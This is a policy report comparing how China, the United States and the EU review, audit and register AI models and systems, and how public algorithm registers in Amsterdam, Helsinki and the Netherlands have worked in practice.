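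They cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They set no threshold for computation or revenue, so they can apply to a small university project as well as a very large model. The project leader must apply for review.

Article 9 of China's new rules on AI ethics review requires an ethics committee "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which makes one compulsory only for organisations whose research touches on ethically sensitive fields. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an English translation, overstates the requirement when it says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set up a committee. An organisation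 without a committee, or with one that lacks the necessary expertise, commissions a review from an outside service centre, which a local authority or ministry may establish. An individual with no employer must also use such a centre.

### What the committee reads

The application consists mainly of three documents. The first is a project plan, which covers:

- the project's purpose, staff and funding
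- how the algorithms will work
- where the data will come from
- how the developer will test the system
- the products, uses and users it expects

The second document is a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

A committee could assess all this before anyone has trained a model, while the design is still easy to change, but it has to rely on the developer's predictions. It learns how the developer plans to test the system, but not the results. The measures don't require the committee to run tests, inspect data or interview staff.

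At least five members must attend a full meeting, including people from the different backgrounds listed in Article 10: AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee may invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but these advisers cannot vote.

A simplified review needs only two committee members. It is available for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, for small changes to an approved plan that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and for follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. If the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee generally has 72 hours to complete its review.

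### The six criteria

Article 15 sets out what the committee should focus on.

| Criterion | What the committee asks |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify its risks? |
| Fairness | Are the choice of training data and the design reasonable? Are there measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"? |
| Control and trustworthiness | Can the system cope with extreme situations and interference? Can users guide it and intervene? |
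| Transparency | Does the developer reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and try to make it explainable? |
| Accountability | Do logs cover every stage of the data and the model? Are the staff qualified? |
| Privacy | Do sufficient measures protect private data from collection through to use? |

These criteria overlap with about half of the ten subjects an ethics audit should cover. The first, whether the project is worth doing at all, goes further than many Western proposals. The criteria omit truthfulness, manipulation, and the pay and conditions of the people who label data. They include sustainable development under well-being, but with no request for figures on energy or water.

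The questions are also general. A committee can ask whether a developer has taken measures against bias, and the developer can answer yes, without either deciding how much bias is too much. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint at the founding of China's national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026. Jiang said that ethical proposals have principles but lack concrete measures, which makes them hard to apply (Liu, 2026, *Bringing Disciplines Together to Serve National Science and Technology Ethics Governance*). Local authorities and professional bodies may write more detailed guidance under Article 34.

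### The decision and what follows

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. It may extend this deadline in complicated cases. A developer asked to make changes cannot proceed without going back to the committee. Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese means a new review after revision.

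A developer who disagrees with the committee's decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good, the committee has seven working days to decide again.

After approval, the person in charge must report changes in the ethical risks. The committee also reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. A language model can change a lot in that time, so catching new risks between reviews depends largely on whether the person in charge reports them promptly.

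### Expert re-examination and Article 26

Three kinds of activity need a second review by outside experts:

- developing systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- developing models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide social consciousness
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks

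The developer applies for the expert review after its own committee has approved the project. Central state-owned companies and national institutions apply to a ministry, and everyone else applies to a provincial authority. The experts have 30 days to assess whether the committee's opinion is reasonable and follows the rules. The committee then makes the final decision based on their response. Projects on the list also need follow-up reviews about every six months instead of every 12.

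Article 26 lets a developer skip the second review, expert re-examination, if two conditions hold. The activity must be subject to registration, filing or administrative approval in an area such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services. The rules for that process must also treat compliance with ethics requirements as "a condition for approval or regulatory content", in Geopolitechs' translation.

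A company that has filed still needs an ethics review. The exemption in Article 26 leaves all other requirements in place, including the committee's own review, the six-monthly follow-ups, and the duty under Article 30 to record listed projects on a national ethics platform.

Whether a public chatbot meets the second condition is less certain. The Chinese text joins "condition for approval" and "regulatory content" with a punctuation mark that can mean either "and" or "or". Geopolitechs used "or", while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "and" in its translation of an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). If the mark means "or", the filing rules only have to deal with ethics somewhere, and they do. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to have a system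 for ethics review, and the 2023 interim measures require providers of generative AI to respect social morality and ethics. If it means "and", ethics must also be a condition of approval, but filing is not formally an approval.

The looser reading is more plausible because Article 26 explicitly mentions filing, which could rarely qualify under the stricter reading. But the article does not specify who decides, so a cautious developer would ask the provincial authority before relying on the looser reading.

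The exemption could remove much of the second item on the list, which covers systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society. The rules use almost the same wording to define which services have to file, so a model of this kind that is released to the public will usually need filing and may then be exempt from expert re-examination. Re-examination would mainly remain for the other two items and for influential systems that are never offered to the public.

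### Whether filing requires proof of ethics review

Geopolitechs also claims that the new system "requires companies to submit proof of ethical review during algorithm filing". It cites no article for this, and the measures contain no such requirement. Article 12 lists documents that the developer gives to the ethics committee, not to the CAC. The platform in Article 30, which records committees and listed projects, is separate from the CAC's register. Article 26 does link review and filing, but it lets filing replace part of the review.

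The claim may have grown out of the 2022 rules, which require a company filing an algorithm to have an ethics review system. An official could reasonably ask for evidence of that system, but a company can have one without having reviewed the particular product. Local offices may ask for more than the national texts require, so a company preparing to file would be wise to have its ethics committee's decision ready.

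### The route for a public chatbot

Suppose Qinghe, an invented company in Hangzhou, plans a chatbot like Alderbrook's. It submits a plan to its ethics committee, which approves the project within 30 days. The chatbot could influence public opinion, so it is on the list for expert re-examination, but the provincial authority agrees that Article 26 applies. Qinghe trains the model, carries out the security assessment and files the service. It launches once it has its number, and files the algorithm within ten working days if it hasn't already. Its committee looks at the project again about six months after approving it.

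Qinghe therefore has to complete both filing and ethics review, and neither is formally a condition of the other. Filing replaces only the experts' second review. A separate company that builds a tutoring app on Qinghe's model would register the app locally. If its own development work poses ethical risks, it would also need an ethics review, because Article 26 does not extend Qinghe's approval to it. Article 18 lets organisations recognise each other's reviews only when they are working on a project together.

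### What changed from the draft

The industry ministry published a draft in August 2025. Article 26 is essentially the same in both versions, but several other provisions changed.

The most important change for an ethics audit is that the final text mentions only the potential risks of a system's expected application, whereas the draft required developers to assess the risks of its "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The developer of a voice-cloning tool for audiobooks could satisfy the new wording without discussing fraud, although a committee could still raise it under the first criterion. The final version also adds measures for monitoring and early warning, which might detect misuse after release.

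The final text makes privacy both a criterion and a general principle, whereas none of the draft's five criteria dealt with it. The final text also drops two principles, respect for intellectual property and accountability. Its section on accountability omits a phrase about being able to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong, and is now mostly a duty to keep records.

In both versions, authorities can entrust expert re-examination to a service centre. The final text adds that a centre cannot carry out both the original review and the re-examination of the same project, which prevents it from checking its own work.

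### The 2026 pilot programme

The ministry began a trial of the system soon after issuing the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted it. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in one or two cities per participating province, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

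The cities had to set up committees and service centres, review real projects, and turn what worked into technical standards. The plan called for more than five standards and a database of ethical risk cases. Each province had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations and use them to help update the list of activities that need one.

In August the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities (Jiang, *Industry Ministry Is Organising AI Ethics Reviews in Several Cities*, 2026). No results had appeared by early December, just after the pilot ended. The most useful figures would be how many projects the committees rejected or sent back, and why. The cities' own reports may not be very critical, because the ministry promised funding and policy support to the regions that performed best. Three re-examinations per province may also give little evidence of how the experts treat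 difficult cases.

### Committees that companies appoint

A developer sets up, funds and staffs its own ethics committee, so the committee has the same conflict of interest as an internal auditor. Appealing to the same committee does not resolve this conflict.

Article 9 of the measures requires effective steps to let the committee work independently, but does not specify them. Article 10 adopts the membership rules of the 2023 measures, which call for at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. However, the quorum rule for AI reviews specifies members' professional backgrounds but not their employers, so five employees with the right qualifications could hold a valid meeting without the outside members. The committee must submit an annual report to the national platform, but the measures do not require it to publish its decisions.

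Service centres are more independent because they do not belong to the developer. But developers still commission their work, and a developer that can choose between centres may prefer a lenient one. Official supervision partly addresses this problem.

Review committees also vary widely in ability, according to Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University quoted in Zhang (2026) in *AI and Ethics*. Liu says committees without the right specialists should at least hire independent advisers. Liu was talking mainly about medicine, where ethics committees have existed for much longer than in AI companies, so new committees for language models are unlikely to be better prepared.

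The objection is strongest for public chatbots. Article 26 lets the developer avoid expert re-examination, which would have been the outside check on the company's committee. The CAC's officials are independent of the company, but they examine a filing for security and content, and the ethics measures don't require them to check whether the committee did its job. Requiring an outside member at every committee meeting and publishing a short reason for each decision would be easy improvements.

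### Ethics and political control

Some critics object that "ethics" in China partly means political control. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the draft's aim as preventing technology that might endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". This is an interpretation, since neither the draft nor the final text mentions the Party in its criteria. The nearest wording is "public order", in the article on scope. The six criteria would fit in a European or American policy, but an official or a company committee could read "social value" politically.

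The objection applies much more strongly to the filing test. Its 31 risks include subversion and damage to the national image as well as racial discrimination and leaks of private information. The 90% pass mark covers all of them, so a pass does not show how a model did on discrimination alone. A model that declines to discuss a sensitive event in Chinese history may also score well on the refusal tests, while an ethics auditor would mark it down for truthfulness. The standard limits blanket refusals by including some questions on politics, history and culture among those a model should answer, but it does not require complete answers.

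Every country bans some content, and a test that mixes legal and ethical requirements can still find ethical faults. It makes sense for a foreign regulator or buyer to ask for the underlying results on discrimination, privacy and accuracy, and to ignore the overall score. A filing number alone is reasonable evidence that a service met China's content rules, but weak evidence that it is fair or honest.

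## What United States and European law requires

No law in the United States requires an outsider to audit a large AI model before its release. The European Union (EU) requires an examination before some AI systems go on sale, but the company that built the system usually carries it out. The American laws on frontier models cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply with all of them without anyone checking its model for bias.

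### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety information but does not require registration or an audit. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue of over $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in them. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating this in the report.

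A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the published promises more credible, but it also gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law on most points. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its main addition is registration, which applies to the company rather than to each model it releases.

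Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These are compliance audits, and they are not timed to model releases. If an auditor finishes in March and the developer releases a new model in April, the next audit may not cover that model for almost a year.

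*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's history fits this pattern. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits from 2026, and a year later the state enacted SB 53 without that requirement.

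### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The federal bill would combine registration, compliance audits and adequacy assessments in one law and give bigger developers more duties. The revenue and spending figures are totals over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
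| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing adequacy assessments |

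Counting AI spending changes which companies the law covers. A start-up with $30 million a year in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be "large" under the bill, but far too small for the main duties in California or New York. A software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI in three years would be large enough for the state duties, but not "large" under the bill. If both have trained frontier models, the start-up's models probably need closer oversight.

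A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would administer most of the FRONTIER Act. The under secretary could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a dangerous model took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, Congress would have to amend the law to cover its developer.

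Registration would work much as it does in New York, but the penalty would be $10,000 a day instead of $1,000. A developer would renew its statement every year, pay a fee, and name people who had owned 5% or more of a private company in the previous five years. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete one.

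### What its auditors would do

The compliance auditor would decide whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its safety framework, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The report would also have to cover the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer would have to give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. But it could require the auditor to read records on its premises and restrict note-taking, which would make it harder for a second auditor to check the work.

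The developer would have only partial control over what the auditor checks. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A framework would have to explain, for example, how the developer sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights from theft, and decides whether to use a model internally. This would partly solve the problem of vague promises, depending on how specific the requirements are.

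The verification organisations would have a harder task. They would review a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, and would have to estimate both a model's benefits and its catastrophic risk to weigh one against the other. The comparison would also include all of a model's benefits but only catastrophic harms. A developer could count medical discoveries and cheaper software as benefits, while thousands of unfair hiring decisions would not count against the model.

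To get a licence, an organisation would submit its methods to the under secretary and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it a strong reason to report problems. Because it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, the threat of losing its licence would be the main check on careless work.

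### What would follow a bad finding

A verification organisation would send each assessment to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Officials could challenge excessive redactions in the published copy.

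The bill does not itself require the developer to follow the recommendations, although the under secretary's regulations could specify when it must. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

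If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, large developers would have to hire their first compliance auditors by 1 February 2028. The licensing rules would be due at the end of July 2027. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation starting one year after the first such organisation had room for a client. If that happened in August 2027, the duty would begin in August 2028. A shortage of auditors would delay it.

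The bill may not pass. LegiScan lists no action since its referral to committee in July. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that Democrats will then control both chambers and thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

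### The dispute over state laws

Most of the argument over the bill concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The argument began with a discussion draft that the bill's two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that these could include all three state frontier laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards.

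The draft would also have overridden laws that bear more directly on ethics, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects. That is a reasonable complaint about the burden on small developers, but the draft would have removed the duty from large ones too and replaced it with reporting focused on frontier models.

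The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but only where these relate to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the Act's targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. Under this wording, AB 2013 would probably survive, and a state could still require developers to undergo bias or privacy audits.

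The new version is less favorable to the states, though, because its override has no end date and takes effect on enactment. The federal duties to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor begin a year later, so California could lose the power to enforce its published frameworks up to a year before federal ones replaced them. The word "new" might leave existing laws in force, but the sponsors clearly do not intend that.

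Supporters argue that companies need one set of rules. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The White House would go further than the bill. It holds that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

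Opponents fear losing working state laws in exchange for a weaker federal one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state laws and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas, but employees in other states would gain none. The legal research group LawAI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

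After the revision, at least one critic praised the FRONTIER Act. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and auditing provisions.

The three state laws require similar documents and only Illinois requires an audit, so concerns about a patchwork of state laws are exaggerated for now. The patchwork would become a serious problem if ten states each required their own annual audit of the same company. A sensible compromise would be to end each state requirement only when the federal requirement that replaces it takes effect.

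### The White House accord

While the bill waits, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September 2026 that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

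- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline breaks a public promise but faces no penalty under the accord itself. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

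It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. The internal controls are supposed to monitor certain "key areas", but the accord's parties have not fully defined them, according to IT Home's Chinese-language account of the meeting. The companies also hire their auditors a month before they have to write the standards for their controls. An auditor who arrives in December could usefully help to shape those standards, but would then be checking the company against them.

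The published deadlines do not require companies to have a model audited before any particular release or to publish any findings. The accord may still be useful, because companies that hire auditors voluntarily will learn how to work with them before any law requires it. Whether its audits are credible depends on contracts that the public has not seen.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on what people use an AI system for, not on how much computation went into it. The Act classes a system as "high-risk" if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, marking exams, deciding on welfare benefits and assisting the police. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

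These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to:

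- identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- examine the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination
- design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene
- test its accuracy, robustness and security
- keep technical documents and make the system record logs

For nearly all the listed uses, the provider compares its own documents and quality controls with these requirements and signs a declaration that the system conforms. No outsider takes part, so this is a first-party audit. An independent "notified body" must take part in assessing some biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. Many regulated products also need a notified body under the laws that already govern them. The provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

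The provider then registers the system in an EU database. Most entries will be public and, unlike New York's list of names, will include the system's purpose, a short account of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is on sale, and the signed declaration. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. If a provider decides that its system poses no significant risk, despite being on the EU's high-risk list, it must register that decision too. Otherwise, a company could exempt itself without leaving a record.

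Suppose a company in Lyon uses Alderbrook's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, and from December 2027 it will have to look for bias before selling the tool. It might well find the gap of 3 percentage points between English and Muslim names. But the Act sets no maximum gap, and the company decides whether its measures against bias are appropriate. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, could disagree later.

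### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some organisations that use a high-risk system must also assess its effects on people's rights before using it for the first time. They describe how and how often they will use it, who it is likely to affect, what specific harm those people might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A public body also puts a summary in the EU database when it registers its use of the system.

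This is the nearest thing in the Act to an ethics audit of an application, because it deals with a real setting and real people. It is still a self-assessment, and the authority does not have to approve it. The duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A state employment office that bought the Lyon company's tool would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool to hire cashiers would not.

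### The EU's largest general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models such as Alderbrook's, whatever people use them for. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

All developers of these models must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the European threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. The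 Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

Notification resembles registration, except that it covers a model. A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025. Its signatories also promise to have independent external evaluators test the model, which the Act itself does not require. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They normally send the Commission a report on the model by the day of its release.

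This is the closest any of these laws comes to an outside audit before release. It falls short because the evaluators supply test results, while the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can disagree, run its own evaluation, and ultimately restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it. A developer that doesn't sign the Code can try to comply in other ways, which may not involve outside evaluators.

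### Before release or at intervals

Outside auditors mostly work at fixed intervals, while the examinations that have to come before release mostly fall to the companies themselves.

| Examination | Who carries it out | Standard | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's model report | Developer | Its own safety framework | By the day of release |
| Illinois's audit | Outside auditor | The developer's safety framework | Every year from 2028 |
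| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Outside auditor | The developer's safety framework | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment (bill) | Licensed verification organisation | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months |
| White House accord | External auditor | Not settled | No date for finishing |
| EU conformity assessment | Usually the provider | The AI Act's requirements | Before sale, and after substantial modification |
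| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | The organisation using the system | Risks to the people affected | Before first use |
| EU evaluation of the largest models | Developer, plus outside evaluators under the Code | Systemic risk | Before release, then as needed |

Periodic audits examine a company's practices as well as a single product, and they don't hold up a release while an auditor finishes a report. But a developer that releases a model every three months could release four between annual audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a substantial modification. A verification organisation would also have to report within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Both measures would shorten the delay in outside scrutiny, but neither would guarantee that anyone independent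 had examined a model before its release.

The best arrangement would probably be a full audit of the company every year and a short outside check of each important model before release, limited to what had changed. The EU's Code comes closer to that than anything in American law.

### Which ethical subjects the laws cover

The EU also asks about more of the ten subjects an ethics audit should examine. The American column in the table covers the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

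| Subject | American frontier laws | EU high-risk systems | EU's largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and consent | No | Origin and suitability of data | Public summary; copyright policy |
| Labour | No | No | No |
| Bias | No | Yes | Only as part of wider risks to rights |
| Privacy | No | Mainly through data protection law | Mainly through data protection law |
| Truthfulness | No | Accuracy for the intended purpose | No specific duty |
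| Manipulation | No | A separate ban on the worst forms | Yes, under the Code |
| Vulnerable users | No | Yes, in managing risks | Only as part of wider risks |
| Human control | Loss of control | Yes | Loss of control |
| Accountability | For catastrophic risk | Quality controls and logs | For systemic risk |
| Environmental cost | No | No | Energy use, in documents for officials |

The American laws deal with two of the ten, and only in part. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some deadly harms. If a model gave hundreds of people dangerous medical advice and 60 of them died, the case would fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not help with a weapon, a crime the model commits on its own, or an escape from human control.

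### Whether the narrow scope is right

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend its narrow scope mainly as a way to protect small companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues in a press release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office that the bill affects only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it does not explain why audits of large ones should leave out bias.

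There are better arguments for limiting audits to catastrophic harm. Victims of an engineered epidemic can't be compensated the way someone wrongly refused a job can, so it makes sense to act earlier against such harm. Civil rights, privacy and consumer laws already cover many ordinary harms, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. People also disagree more about what is fair than about how many people have died, so a law that required auditors to check for fairness without defining it would leave them to settle a political argument. A narrow bill may also be easier to pass. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, calls the FRONTIER Act imperfect but wants a bill that can become law in this Congress.

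The argument against this is that those other laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and often to the company that used the model rather than the one that can fix it. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Harm of this kind also adds up, as Alderbrook's hiring gap would, but no frontier auditor would look for it because no single incident would be a catastrophe.

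A narrow audit can also mislead customers. Once a developer publishes a favourable report from an independent auditor, many customers will assume that someone has also checked the model for bias and privacy. The auditor could easily state on the first page of the report what the audit did not examine.

The narrow scope is easiest to justify for the emergency powers. A government that could suspend a model because officials considered it unfair or untruthful would have great power over what people read, and a future administration could abuse that power. An audit report does not suspend a model, so this objection is much weaker against wider audits.

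Congress could therefore keep the emergency orders for catastrophic risk and ask the annual auditor to report more facts, such as error rates by dialect, how the developer obtained its data, and what its contractors pay the people who label it. The auditor would not need to decide whether an error rate was fair, because regulators, courts and customers could judge that from the figures. Auditors would need extra people for this work, though. The bill requires them to have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and an expert on biological weapons may know very little about dialects or labour contracts.

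## How public registers of algorithms and models have worked

Cities and governments have kept public registers of algorithms since 2020, long enough to show how fully organisations report and whether anyone uses the entries. Most of these registers list software that public bodies use, such as a city's parking cameras, rather than large models built by private companies. China's register is the main exception. Existing registers are still the best evidence of what a register of large models might achieve, because both kinds rely on organisations to describe their own systems.

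### The case for a register of large models

Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national register in July 2023, when officials knew only what developers had chosen to tell them and developers could only guess what their competitors were building. The register would cover models with abilities close to or somewhat beyond GPT-4's. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it at first. Developers would report in confidence to protect their trade secrets. A developer that lied could lose its registration, and it would then be illegal for anyone to use its model.

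Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration before heavier rules because nobody yet knew what the models could do, so legislators would have had to guess which uses to restrict. Running a register would also give the government a group of officials who understood the technology. They could use the register immediately to enforce existing laws, such as export controls, and later to design licences or audits if needed. Governments already register securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens for similar reasons.

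The argument that registration would expose developers who try to avoid it is less convincing, because a register contains no information about a company that stays off it. The rest of the case for registration depends on developers reporting fully and on officials being able to use what they receive.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020. According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for managing its library's collection. Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that analyses reports of problems in public spaces, and an algorithm that estimates how likely it is that someone is letting a home to tourists illegally. Each entry described the system's data, how it worked and who was responsible for it.

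The cities chose what to include. A year later, *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) still counted only eight entries across the cities' registers. Amsterdam had withdrawn two others during 2021, including one on cameras that enforced social distancing, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why. Amsterdam's register also left out systems that other organisations ran in the city. Its parking entry did not cover commercial scanning cars, and its entry on crowd monitoring did not mention police trials of facial recognition in the same places.

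Amsterdam later expanded its list considerably. It merged its register into the national one in January 2025, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), and had 69 entries there by June 2026.

### The Dutch national register

The Netherlands opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies describe what each algorithm does, its legal basis, its risks and the data it uses, though the form has no separate field for training data. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that the organisation using a system usually writes its register entry, and that nobody independent has to verify it. The interior ministry has asked the government's Audit Service to study how consistently organisations fill in their entries, which would be useful, although consistent entries can still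 be wrong.

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) that more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing by July 2025. By June 2026 about half of the 342 municipalities had at least one entry, but Maastricht and Dordrecht still had none. The authority wants registration to become compulsory for public bodies.

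The authority also found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and readers may learn very little even from those entries. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The entry named the tool's data sources, the laws it applied and the complaints procedure. It also stated that the city had carried out a rights assessment and a data protection assessment, but the only information it gave about each was the word "yes".

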